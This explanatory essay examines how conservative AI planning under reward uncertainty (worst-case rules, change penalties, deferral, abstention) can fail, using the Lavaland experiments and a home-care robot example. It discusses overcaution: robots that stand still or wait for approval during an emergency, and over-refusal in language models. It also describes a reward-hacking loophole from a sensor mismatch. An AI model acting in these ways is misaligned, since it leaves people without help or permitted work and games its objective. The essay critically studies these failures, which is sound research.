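# When inaction is not safe: the limits of conservatism under reward uncertainty

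## What conservatism under reward uncertainty is

Conservatism under reward uncertainty is a family of AI safety design proposals for agents (programs or robots that choose actions in pursuit of a goal) whose designers cannot specify the goal completely. The goal is usually given as a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the agent tries to maximise the score. A conservative policy, or way of acting, gives up some expected reward to avoid outcomes that might be very bad or have no precedent. Depending on the proposal, the agent plans for the worst objective its designers could plausibly have meant, keeps its effects on the world small, asks somebody what to do, or does nothing. All of these responses rely on some option being safe, so the difficult cases are those in which no option is safe or the option that looked safe does harm.

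### The reward function as evidence

People design a reward function with particular situations in mind and test the agent in them, so the function is a fair guide to what they want in those situations but not in others. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that an agent should treat the function as an observation about the designer's intentions, made in a particular setting, and infer from it what the designer might have meant.

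In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients. Once in use, it meets a counter with a vase on it. Nothing in its training shows whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral. Adding vases to the training would settle this case, but Plaut argues that no training can cover every situation, partly because the world keeps changing after the training ends. A situation is out-of-distribution when it is unlike those in the agent's training and tests.

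Bayes' rule makes the ambiguity exact. The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities that it assigns to candidate reward functions before any evidence. It then updates them on the evidence e, which might be the reward function as written, or a person's demonstrations or corrections:

P(r | e) ∝ P(e | r) × P(r)

The result is the reward posterior, the probabilities the agent assigns to candidate reward functions after seeing evidence of what its designers want. Suppose three candidates differ only in the reward they assign to a broken vase, which is −10, 0 or +10. On a counter without vases, the same coffee-making behaviour is best under all three, and a designer who held any of them would have written the same instructions. P(e | r) is then equal for all three and cancels, so the odds between them stay at their prior values, however many cups of coffee the agent makes on such counters.

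In practice the posterior may move a little. If the prior links vases to mugs, a scolding over a broken mug is some evidence about vases. But whoever chose the prior also chose that link, and in a really novel situation the posterior depends mostly on the prior.

### Why uncertainty alone does not produce caution

One might expect an agent with a wide posterior over the vase to leave the vase alone. If it maximises expected reward, it need not. Write V(π, r) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the reward function r. Rewards add up over time, so V is linear in r, and averaging over the posterior gives

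Σ P(rᵢ | e) V(π, rᵢ) = V(π, r̄), where r̄ = Σ P(rᵢ | e) rᵢ

The right-hand side contains a single reward function, the posterior mean. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out in an appendix, planning in expectation over many candidates is the same as planning for their average, which throws away the uncertainty that the inference worked to obtain. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same linearity to show that the best policy for the mean reward also minimises Bayesian regret. (Regret is how much worse an option scores than the best available option under the same reward function; Bayesian regret averages this over the posterior.)

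Suppose the coffee robot can knock the vase aside and break it, or go round it, which lowers its reward by 1. If the robot thinks a broken vase is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the mean is 0, so knocking the vase aside has an expected reward 1 higher than going round. The robot acts just as it would if its designers had told it that vases do not matter. Widening the range to −1,000 and +1,000 changes nothing. If the probabilities are instead 50, 40 and 10 per cent, the mean falls to −4 and the robot goes round. It does so because its prior is pessimistic, and it would do the same if it were certain that a broken vase was worth exactly −4.

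The mean can also be a poor summary of the evidence. *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an earlier finding that the best policy for the posterior mean may be inconsistent with the demonstrations the agent learned from.

More importantly, the equation describes an agent that fixes its whole plan now. An agent that expects to learn more can have good reason to be careful even if it maximises plain expected reward. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) studied an agent that learns the true objective later. Its best plan balances reward under the provisional objective against the ability to carry out a range of future tasks, so it avoids destroying things it may need. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyses an agent that can act at once, do nothing or defer to a human. Deferring is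 optimal if the agent is uncertain and the human is rational, but it can be suboptimal if the agent is certain and the human makes mistakes. In both papers, the agent is cautious because it is uncertain and expects useful information. If that information will not arrive before the decision, the designer has to add a further rule to make the agent cautious.

That rule is still a separate choice in current work. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a way to infer a posterior from demonstrations and then allows either expected return or a risk-averse criterion, such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst fraction of outcomes.

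The available rules fall into roughly four families. Worst-case planning, or maximin, chooses the option whose lowest score across the candidate reward functions or world-models is highest. Penalties on change subtract points for departures from a baseline, the state or policy against which the designer measures the agent's effects or deviations. Deferral hands a decision to a human or another trusted policy, often called a mentor. Abstention means taking a fallback action when the agent judges itself too uncertain to go on with its task. The fallback may be the null action, which is the action labelled "do nothing" in a formal model, or something else.

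Designers can combine these methods. *SafeCommit* (2026), a control scheme for agents that rely on stored memories, permits only actions that are safe across all the possibilities the agent has retained, and may rank those actions by reward minus a penalty for side effects. If no action qualifies, the agent gathers information. If no further information seems worth gathering, it defers, escalates or abstains, and if its budget runs out, it returns a "conservative fallback". The scheme is only as safe as this fallback, which the designer has to supply.

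### The case for caution

The best argument for conservatism starts from errors that cannot be repaired. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible", since people can adequately repair some errors that they cannot reverse. He illustrates the problem with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to a reward of 1 for ever and the other to 0 for ever. An agent that learns by trial and error can discover which is which only by taking one of them, and if it takes the wrong one, it cannot recover. Most learning algorithms with theoretical guarantees try everything and assume that any error is recoverable, which would be unacceptable for a robotic surgeon.

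A missed gain is usually different. If it turns out that the owner wanted the vase broken, the robot can break it tomorrow.

Environmental economists worked out this asymmetry in the 1970s, and the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* illustrates it with a forest that a government can preserve or convert to farmland. Conversion is permanent, but a preserved forest can still be converted later. If the government waits and learns that the forest is valuable, it keeps the forest, for a total of 320. If it learns the opposite, it converts the forest late, for a total of 140, where a binding promise to preserve it would have yielded 60. If the two discoveries are equally likely, waiting is worth 230 on average and the promise 190. Waiting also beats immediate conversion in this example. The gain comes from deciding after learning more about the forest's value, and economists call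 it quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the comparison uses expected values throughout.

An agent that searches through very many plans has two more reasons to be cautious. First, the plan with the highest estimated score is likely to be one the agent has overestimated, and its overestimates are probably worst where it has least experience. Second, people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a large and unfamiliar change seems more likely to hurt them than to help. Together these reasons make a reasonable case for a pessimistic prior about unfamiliar options, though they don't show that such options are always bad.

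### What the argument needs

The OECD says explicitly that there is nothing to gain by waiting when the ignorance cannot be resolved. The forest example also depends on the forest staying as it is while the government thinks. This condition fails in climate policy, where postponing a decision avoids sunk costs but lets the warming and its damage continue.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, described two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. Money spent on reducing emissions cannot be recovered, which favours waiting. Damage to an ecosystem may be permanent, which favours acting now. Which of them dominates depends on the problem. Pindyck reports the economist Charles Kolstad's result that if adopting a policy has no sunk cost, faster learning calls for lower initial emissions, but if some of the cost is sunk, the effect of uncertainty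 on initial emissions is ambiguous. In Pindyck's own basic model, greater uncertainty about the future cost of pollution raises the level of harm at which adopting the policy becomes worthwhile. A regulator who followed that rule would wait longer because it was less sure, and pollution would continue in the meantime. It is therefore not obvious in advance whether acting or waiting is more cautious.

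The argument applies to an artificial agent only if the agent has a fallback that is available, sacrifices little and does less harm than acting. Formal models can assume such a fallback. Plaut describes a model, developed with Sarah Liaw, in which abstaining always yields a reward of 0, while acting in an unfamiliar state can yield an arbitrarily bad one. A reference point is an outcome that has value zero under every candidate reward function. If the designer makes "do nothing" the reference point, doing nothing counts as harmless in the model, even if it causes harm in reality.

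Plaut replies that by abstention he means a fallback policy that is known to be safe, which may involve more than standing still. He accepts that an agent must sometimes take risks, and in those cases he would have a supervisor decide whether to take them. A defender of conservatism can add that if a fallback is harmful, the designer should pick a better one. This seems right, but the designer must then foresee the situations in which the agent will use the fallback, and the original problem was that designers could not foresee every situation.

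### Five ways the need can go unmet

Imagine a robot that looks after an elderly man in his home. It fetches things, reminds him to take his pills and can phone a nurse. One evening he falls in the hallway and cannot get up.

Every option may be new. In training, the robot never lifted a person, left one lying on a floor or called an ambulance, so a rule against unfamiliar actions forbids all three. Worst-case planning gives little more guidance, because each option could end terribly. Lifting him could displace a fracture, leaving him could kill him, and an ambulance could take him to a hospital against his firm wishes. The robot still has to do one of these things or something equally unfamiliar.

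Inaction may cause harm. Suppose the designers gave the null action a score of zero and penalized every change the robot causes. Standing still then looks best, even when a man is lying on a cold floor with a bleeding head. Human reviewers might not catch the mistake, because people tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting (omission bias).

The designers may instead have planned for falls but misjudged the fallback. They programmed the robot to help a fallen patient back to his chair, which worked well in trials with people who had slipped without being hurt. But this patient has broken his hip, and the robot's sensors do not detect the break, so it follows the approved procedure and moves him. Making the robot quicker to use this fallback would make the problem worse.

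The agent may also stop acting. Deferring to the nurse is sensible if she answers, but if she does not, a rule that requires her approval leaves the robot waiting beside the patient. The paralysis can outlast the emergency. After one surprise, the robot might treat more and more of the household as too uncertain, until it no longer brings the man his water or his pills. It would have trouble recovering by itself because, in the model Plaut describes, an agent that abstains does not observe what acting would have brought, so one that always abstains learns nothing. A milder form of this failure in language models is over-refusal, where the model refuses a request it should have met.

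Finally, a robot may be too cautious for anyone to adopt. Suppose the robot would have handled the man's fall perfectly, but it also phones the nurse before making each cup of tea. The family replaces it with a robot that asks less often, so the cautious one isn't there to help when he falls.

*UBP2* (2026) gives some idea of how much caution can reduce performance. It presents a method for training simulated robots from preferences, which favours uncertain courses of action during training to encourage exploration. In one test, the researchers made the trained system avoid uncertainty instead. Success fell from 86.2 to 51.0 per cent on one task, from 77.7 to 30.8 on another and from 36.4 to 6.4 on a third, though only from 89.5 to 85.9 on a fourth. The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 20 points or more for three of the four cautious results, and the test did not measure any harm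 that caution might have prevented. The researchers speculate that uncertainty in their system was useful for deciding what to explore but was an unreliable guide to risk. If so, penalising uncertainty steered the robots away from actions that were merely unfamiliar.

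## Lavaland: planning for the worst case and the choice of zero point

Lavaland is a grid of squares in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a simulated robot that plans for the worst reward function its designer could plausibly have meant. The test dates from 2017 and does not show what current AI systems can do, but it illustrates the main attraction of conservative planning, because the robot avoided a danger that its designer had never mentioned. The paper's appendix also describes a problem that later methods have run into. The lowest score across several reward functions depends on where each function has its zero, and the evidence about the designer's wishes does not determine where to set it.

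### From a written reward to a posterior

Alice, the designer in the running example, wants a robot that drives quickly to a target and avoids grass where it can. She describes each route ξ by a list of features φ(ξ), such as the number of dirt, grass and lava squares it crosses, and gives each feature a weight. The reward for a route is the weighted sum wᵀφ(ξ). The weights she writes down, w̃, are a proxy for the weights w* that would express what she wants.

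The central assumption is that Alice is more likely to write a proxy if it produces behaviour on the training map M̃ that is good by her true standards:

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ is the average feature list of the routes that the robot takes on the training map when it follows the proxy. The number β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. At β = 0 she writes them at random, and as β grows she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the reward posterior:

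P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ exp(β wᵀφ̃) P(w) / Z(w)

The term Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the proxies Alice could have written. Without it, a reward function that gave every route a high reward would look like a good explanation of whatever proxy she wrote.

The training map has no lava, so the lava weight drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). As with the vase, the robot has little information beyond its prior. It ends up fairly certain about dirt and grass but uncertain about lava, as we would want.

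Z(w) is slow to compute because each proxy in the sum requires solving a separate planning problem. The researchers tried two approximations. One sums over a sample of proxies. The other applies inverse reinforcement learning, the standard way of inferring a reward function from behaviour, as if Alice had given β demonstrations of the behaviour φ̃.

Experiments with people give some support to the assumption about designers. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) asked participants to write a separate reward function for each training environment, then combined these functions using the same observation model. Participants took 51.4 per cent less time than when they wrote one function for all the environments, and regret on new environments was 69.8 per cent lower. In the gridworld part of the study, however, participants were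 trying to reproduce a route on the screen, not express their own wishes. The planner also used the posterior mean, so the results support the inference but are not evidence for or against worst-case planning.

### What the robot did

Alice's training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared how often the robot touched a lava square with how often a robot that took the proxy literally did.

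The experiment had four versions. In the first, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, including lava. The proxy reward contained no penalty for lava, so the literal robot could drive across it, while the cautious robot went round. The second version modelled reward hacking, in which an agent scores well through a loophole. Two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain in training, but on the test map one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot might head for the lava as if it were the target. The cautious robot went to the terrain that both sensors identified as the target.

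The other two versions had no lava feature. The robot instead received 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. Alice valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 samples of the known terrains turned the raw numbers into rewards, and the results were much like those of the first two versions. In the other, a classifier first sorted every square into one of the known terrains, and all the methods did considerably worse. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as the target before the robot reasoned about rewards.

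So the robot often avoided a hazard that nobody had told it about, which counts in favour of the design. But the test was easy. Ninety-five per cent of each test map was familiar, so the robot could usually reach the target over ground it knew. The unfamiliar terrain was also always harmful, so a robot that avoided everything new would score perfectly on a measure that counts contacts with lava.

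### Two ways to take the minimum

Since planning for expected reward would have used only the average lava weight, the researchers added a worst-case rule. They drew a set of weights wᵢ from the posterior and tried two versions of the rule. The first finds the lowest total score for the whole route:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ)

The second finds the lowest score separately at each time step and adds these up, where s_t is the state at step t:

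ξ* = argmax over ξ of Σₜ minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(s_t)

The second rule is more conservative because a different candidate can supply the minimum at each step. Suppose one candidate assigns −10 to red floor and +2 to blue, another assigns +2 to red and −10 to blue, and a route crosses one square of each. Both candidates score the whole route at −8, so that is its value under the first rule. Under the second rule its value is −20, because the rule takes the first candidate's −10 for the red square and the second's −10 for the blue one. Neither candidate scores the route that low, so the robot is planning for an objective that it is certain Alice does not hold.

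Even so, the per-step rule did substantially better in the researchers' preliminary comparison. They suspect this has to do with sampling. The robot works with a finite set of sampled weights, and the per-step rule can rely on a different pessimistic sample for each kind of terrain, whereas the whole-route rule needs a single sample that is pessimistic about all of them at once.

Suppose, for example, that the robot draws 20 samples, each with a one-in-ten chance of being very pessimistic about lava and, independently, a one-in-ten chance of being very pessimistic about a second new terrain. The chance that each terrain has at least one pessimistic sample is about 77 per cent, but the chance that at least one sample is pessimistic about both is only about 18 per cent. If this explanation is right, the per-step rule did better because it compensated for having too few samples. With more samples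 the advantage should shrink, but the extra pessimism would remain.

### Why the zero matters

Both rules have a more basic problem. Suppose the robot has two candidate weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two actions with features a₁ = (5, 2) and a₂ = (1, 3). Subtracting the features of a₂ from both actions changes a₁ to (4, −1) and a₂ to (0, 0).

| Action | Score under (1, 0) | Score under (0, 1) | Lowest score |
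|---|---|---|---|
| a₁, original features | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| a₂, original features | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| a₁, after the shift | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| a₂, after the shift | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The worst-case rule picks a₁ with the original features and a₂ after the shift, even though the actions and Alice's possible wishes are the same. a₁ still scores 4 points higher than a₂ under the first candidate, and a₂ still scores 1 point higher than a₁ under the second.

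Shifting every feature list by a constant φ₀ adds wᵀφ₀ to each score. For any one candidate, that amount is the same for all actions, so it can't affect a choice based on a single candidate or on the average of several. If the two candidates are equally likely, a₁ has an expected lead of 1.5 both before and after the shift. But the amount differs between candidates, so the shift can change which candidate gives an action its lowest score. Under a worst-case rule, the robot's choice can therefore depend on whether a programmer records the number of grass squares or the number above some typical figure, which ought to be a matter of convenience.

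The shifted case also shows how a reference point affects the robot's choice. Because a₂ scores zero under every candidate, another action can beat it only by scoring above zero under all of them. If a₁ scores below zero under even one candidate, the robot chooses a₂, however high a₁ scores under the others.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) shows a similar result for deciding who should receive a treatment when unmeasured factors may have distorted the data. A rule that maximises the worst-case improvement over a baseline keeps the baseline decision whenever the range of possible effects includes zero. Patients for whom the effect is in doubt therefore go untreated if the baseline is no treatment, and stay on treatment if the baseline is treatment.

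The inference in Lavaland cannot learn the right zero from evidence, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that their posterior stays the same when all the features in the training map shift by a constant. This property is sensible, since Alice's choice of proxy reveals only how she compares one behaviour with another, but it means the planner needs information that the inference discards by design.

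The same gap appears in reward models, which score a language model's answers and learn from people's choices between pairs of them. These choices determine only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt fits the choices equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that if several reward models have different constants, the minimum of their scores is meaningless. They added a training term that pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which puts the zero roughly midway between the answers that people compared. Even with this term, they found that taking the minimum across the models worked less well than using the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) instead has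 the designer choose a reference response and measure every other response against it.

### Three reference points

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three reference points. All three remove the dependence on how the programmer encodes the features, because shifting the features shifts the reference by the same amount. They differ in what the robot falls back on when it is unsure.

The first sets the features of the initial state to zero, so a robot with very uncertain rewards tries to stay where it is.

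The second subtracts φ̃, the average features of the robot's behaviour on the training map. A route that matches this average scores zero under every candidate, so an uncertain robot tries to reproduce what it did in training.

The third subtracts a different number for each candidate, the log normaliser:

cᵢ = log ∫ exp(wᵢᵀφ(ξ)) dξ

This is a softened version of the best score available under wᵢ, so the robot favours routes that do fairly well by each candidate's own standards. In the example above, a₁ then has a lowest score of about −1.3 and a₂ of about −4.0, and the robot picks a₁. (Regret, a closely related repair, compares each score with the exact best.)

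The average training features did best. The researchers attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the robot could usually find a route much like those it had taken before, despite the lava. They expected the best choice of zero point to depend on the situation and left the question to later work.

This explanation seems plausible, and it limits what one can conclude. Matching the training average is a good default when a training-like route exists and is still a good idea. Alice at least implicitly approved of that behaviour when she settled on her proxy, so there is more reason to use it as the reference point than the square where the robot happened to start. But that default was nearly always available on the maps used for the comparison, so the results can't show how the three reference points would rank on a map where it wasn't.

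### A start square that is flooding

Fixing the initial state's reward at zero is appealing because a robot that stays put will not drive into lava. But it also makes staying put look harmless under every candidate reward function, whatever is happening on the start square.

Suppose the robot's start square is flooding, and the only way out is across a type of metal grating it has never encountered. One candidate reward function assigns −50 to staying and 0 to crossing. The other penalizes flooding less and gratings more, assigning −5 to staying and −6 to crossing. The worst case is −50 for staying and −6 for crossing, so the robot leaves.

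If the initial state is set to zero under both candidates, staying scores 0 under each, while crossing scores +50 under the first and −1 under the second. The worst case for crossing is −1, so the robot stays in the water. It gives up a possible gain of 50 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The robot would still stay if the flood damage were 5,000 under the first candidate.

The robot isn't stuck in every such case. It crosses if crossing is better than staying under every candidate, because crossing then scores above zero under each of them. The reference point requires unanimity for leaving but not for staying. That might be a fair rule if the start square were known to be safe, but the robot applies it to whatever square it starts on. Rising water can also change the scores later if some feature records its depth. If none does, every further minute on the square is worth zero too.

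Placing the zero at an outcome known to be acceptable is sound advice, but someone has to know which outcomes are acceptable, and researchers still disagree about where a natural zero lies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, draw the line between beneficial and detrimental performance at the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent. By that standard, a robot that watches a flood that would have come anyway has done neither harm nor good. Designers who penalize change face much the same question when they choose a baseline.

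### Reference points in later planners

Most later methods still compare the agent with some known behaviour. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst of all the reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy. They measure the correlation on the situations that a reference policy visits, and they require every candidate reward function to have the same mean and spread there. In their implementation the mean is zero, so the reference policy sets the zero point, as average training behaviour did in Lavaland.

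Fixing the spread removes another arbitrary choice. If the weights (0, 1) in the earlier example become (0, 0.3), that candidate ranks the actions as before. But a₁'s lowest score falls to 0.6 and a₂'s to 0.9, so the worst-case rule's choice changes again. Comparing minimums therefore requires a common scale as well as a common zero.

In five test environments, the policies that Liu and colleagues trained had better worst-case returns than those from an earlier method, which optimises the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy. But the difficulty with lava remains, because nothing constrains the candidate reward functions in situations the reference policy never visits, and the worst of them can assign those situations an arbitrarily low reward. The guarantee of improvement covers only policies that stay within the situations the reference policy visits.

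Another response is to give the worst case less weight. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) argue in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* that a robot is overly conservative if it avoids a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. They say a self-driving car that detects a strange object in the road should slow down or change lanes, but a vacuum cleaner that meets a strange floor pattern faces much less risk. Even for cars, they think planning only for unlikely disasters can lead to absurd behaviour, such as never merging onto a busy motorway.

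Their method maximises a mixture of expected reward and conditional value at risk, and the user sets the balance. This also makes the choice of zero point matter less. In the two-action example, suppose the candidates are equally likely and conditional value at risk counts only the lower of the two scores. If expected reward has more than 40 per cent of the weight, the robot picks a₁ with either set of features. With less weight than that, shifting the zero point still reverses its choice. The mixture therefore helps most when the user is willing to give up much of the protection against the worst case.

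Brown and colleagues also offer a version that uses an expert demonstrator as the reference point for scoring the agent. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), which extends the approach, notes that measuring performance this way makes it riskier to enter states that the demonstrator did not visit.

### The pot of gold and the case for asking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged their approach's main drawback, which is that the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. The training map contains neither, so Alice's proxy is equally uninformative about both, and a large enough sample from a broad posterior will include some weights that make gold terrible. They expected progress to come from using the posterior to decide what to ask the designer.

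*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with an example about booking flights. Alice likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her reward function until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 non-stop one, and doesn't notice that she has left out overnight flights. No method could infer her view of them from that choice alone. The assistant therefore asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. Her answer reveals the missing preference. In simulations, as few as five small questions led to better choices in new situations than the original method did. These agents planned with the posterior mean rather than cautiously, so they became safer by learning more.

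The robot can also ask the designer before it goes into use. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) had a simulated car search for traffic situations in which the current reward function was likely to fail and show them to the designer, who could then revise it. This improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly. The method works best when the situations available during development include everything the car will meet later. If they don't, the designer may never see the case that matters, as happened with lava.

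*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes an agent that meets environments in batches, asks questions about each batch, and plans risk-aversely until it has learned the reward function. Liampas tested two kinds of risk-averse planning on a 12-by-12 grid. One used the worst-case reward at each step across 10 or 100 sampled reward functions, and the other used the average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance.

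With these questions, the agent identified the reward function after 10 to 30 updates of its posterior in the three set-ups. The earlier active method came close to the best behaviour after about 50 questions but never fully identified the function. When new features appeared in every batch, the agent still reached the best performance after about 40 updates. All the answers came from a program that knew the true reward function, and Liampas accepts that people would find the questions harder.

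However, while the agent was uncertain, its caution led it to take very safe routes with much less reward. In the routes that Liampas illustrates, both kinds of cautious planner stayed close to the start. The loss disappeared abruptly once the agent was almost sure of the reward function, but by then a planner that ignored risk did just as well, so caution reduced reward for as long as it made a difference. The cautious agent's rewards did vary less, with about half the variance of the incautious planner's when new features first appeared. But that variance was calculated under the agent's own posterior, and the experiment had no separate measure of harm.

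Of the plans that Liampas tried, the penalty on variance with a multiplier of 1 gave the best results. With this penalty, the robot's choice can still depend on the zero point. In the two-action example with equally likely candidates, a₁ scores 3.5 − 2.25 = 1.25 and a₂ scores 2 − 1 = 1, so the robot picks a₁. If we subtract the features of a₂ from both actions, a₁ scores 1.5 − 6.25 = −4.75 and a₂ scores 0, so the robot picks a₂. An action whose features match the reference point always has zero variance.

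Liampas uses the term "blindness to success" for an agent that cares so much about certainty that it ignores its goal and stays in states it considers safe. If the penalty for uncertainty is high enough, the agent may choose a harmful action because its result is certain. Suppose a harmful action is certain to score −5, while the action the designer intended has an expected reward of 10 with a standard deviation of 6. If the agent subtracts the variance from the expected reward, the intended action scores 10 − 36 = −26, so the agent chooses the harmful action.

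## When every option is unfamiliar: worst case against regret

The Lavaland robot could avoid lava because most of the map was familiar terrain. The home-care robot standing over a fallen man has no familiar option, so it needs a way to compare bad possibilities.

An agent with only unfamiliar options can choose among them by worst-case planning or by minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret across the candidate reward functions is smallest. The two rules can give opposite answers, and which looks sensible depends on the rewards those functions assign.

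### Precaution when every course is risky

Lawyers and philosophers found the same difficulty in the precautionary principle, which international treaties have stated in various forms since the 1980s. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) gives a general version: if an activity can lead to a catastrophe for human health or the environment, people should take measures to prevent it even when science has not fully established the causes.

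The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the early 2000s that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including inaction. Regulators who hold back a new drug until they are sure it is safe protect some patients from its side effects but may leave others to die of the disease it treats. If a possible serious harm is enough to rule out an option, both approval and delay are ruled out. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. For example, they feel a loss more keenly than a benefit they never received, and they tend to assume that nature is benign. A designer who labels an agent's null action "safe" may be making the same mistake.

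Sunstein still favoured a narrower principle aimed at catastrophes, so he was not objecting to caution in general. His objection also does not strictly apply to maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcomes and so always puts at least one first, though the ranking can still be a bad one.

### Waiting to save one point

Suppose the robot can wait or call an ambulance and is considering two reward functions. Under R1, the man wants treatment. Under R2, he dislikes hospitals so much that he would slightly rather stay on the floor.

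| Option | R1 | R2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | −5 | −5 | −5 | 25 |
| Act (call) | 20 | −6 | −6 | 1 |

A maximin agent waits, giving up a possible gain of 25 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The robot on the flooding square did much the same, but in that case the designer had caused the problem by setting the starting state to zero. Here the agent waits even though waiting counts as harmful under both reward functions.

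If R1 has probability p, calling has an expected score of 20p − 6(1 − p), or 26p − 6. This is higher than −5 whenever p is above 1/26, so a robot that maximises expected reward calls the ambulance if it gives R1 even a 4 per cent chance.

The economist John Harsanyi made a similar complaint against the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would use maximin. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, wrote that the rule has "highly paradoxical implications". In his example, someone living in New York must choose between a tedious, badly paid job there and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the person must therefore take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however good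 the Chicago job is.

The example works only if we treat staying in New York as free of deadly risk. People die there too, and once we count that possibility, the worst outcome of either job is death and maximin ranks the jobs equally. So the rule's result depends on which risks somebody has decided to count, which is close to Sunstein's point.

### Comparing each option with the best available

Minimax regret asks how much the agent could lose by its choice, rather than how bad things could get. With V(π, r) again standing for the total reward that policy π can expect under r, the rule is

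Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

π* = argmin over π of maxᵣ Regret(π, r)

In the ambulance example, the best available score under R1 is 20, so waiting has a regret of 25 and calling has none. Under R2 the best score is −5, so calling has a regret of 1. The robot calls because the largest regret for calling is 1, compared with 25 for waiting.

Adding a constant to every score under one reward function raises the best score and the chosen option's score equally, so the regrets stay the same. Minimax regret therefore doesn't need the kind of reference point that the worst-case planner needed in Lavaland.

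Minimax regret also ignores reward functions under which the choice makes no difference. Suppose the robot adds a third candidate that assigns −100 to both options. Both options now have a lowest score of −100, so maximin cannot choose between them. Neither option has any regret under the new candidate, so a robot using minimax regret still calls the ambulance. This is an advantage when everything is unfamiliar, because a broad enough set of candidates will probably include some that make every option look terrible.

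### Using regret to decide what to ask

Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, worked out the regret rule for agents whose designers have only partly specified the reward function. They trace the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. Their agent needs no probabilities, only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It treats every reward function within those bounds as possible. If its policy has a maximum regret of δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ under any of those functions.

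Worst-case policies are fairly easy to compute one step at a time, but minimax regret does not seem to break down into steps. Step-by-step planning would let an imagined adversary choose a different reward function at each step, which is the extra pessimism that the per-step rule had in Lavaland. Regan and Boutilier instead alternate between two problems. They first find the policy with the least regret against a short list of reward functions, each paired with its best policy. They then search all the permitted reward functions for the one under which the new policy has the most regret, and add it to the list. When the search finds no reward function that gives the policy more regret than those already on the list, the policy is optimal.

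The search takes up most of the computing time, which grows faster than the number of states. An approximate version had an average error well under 10 per cent.

The agent could act on its minimax-regret policy, but the paper is mainly about using the policy to choose questions. In each question, the agent asks whether the reward for a certain action in a certain state is above the midpoint of its bounds, so either answer halves the range. Under one strategy, the agent asks about the reward with the widest bounds. Under the other, it also considers how often its current policy, or the rival policy that causes that policy the most regret, would collect each reward.

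The researchers tested both strategies on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. With the second strategy, the regret-based agent found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average, and could prove that it had an optimal one after fewer than 100. By then the bounds still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Asking about the widest bounds reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent of the original, but regret fell more slowly. The agent could therefore choose well without learning most of what its user wanted, provided it asked about the rewards that affected its choice.

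A larger problem, dividing computing resources between two servers, had 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, and the agent asked about only 12 per cent of the combinations. A worst-case planner with the same strategy for choosing questions asked about 68 per cent of them.

In the random problems, after the very early stages, the regret-based agent overtook the worst-case planners even on the lowest possible score, which they were designed to maximise. It did so by asking more useful questions. A robot that has to act before anyone can answer is still in those early stages, so this result doesn't help it much. The answers also came from a program that knew the true rewards, and the experimenters drew those rewards uniformly from a fixed range, so the random problems contained no rare disasters that would have justified pessimism. The tests are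 good evidence for using regret to choose questions, but weaker evidence for acting on it when nobody can answer.

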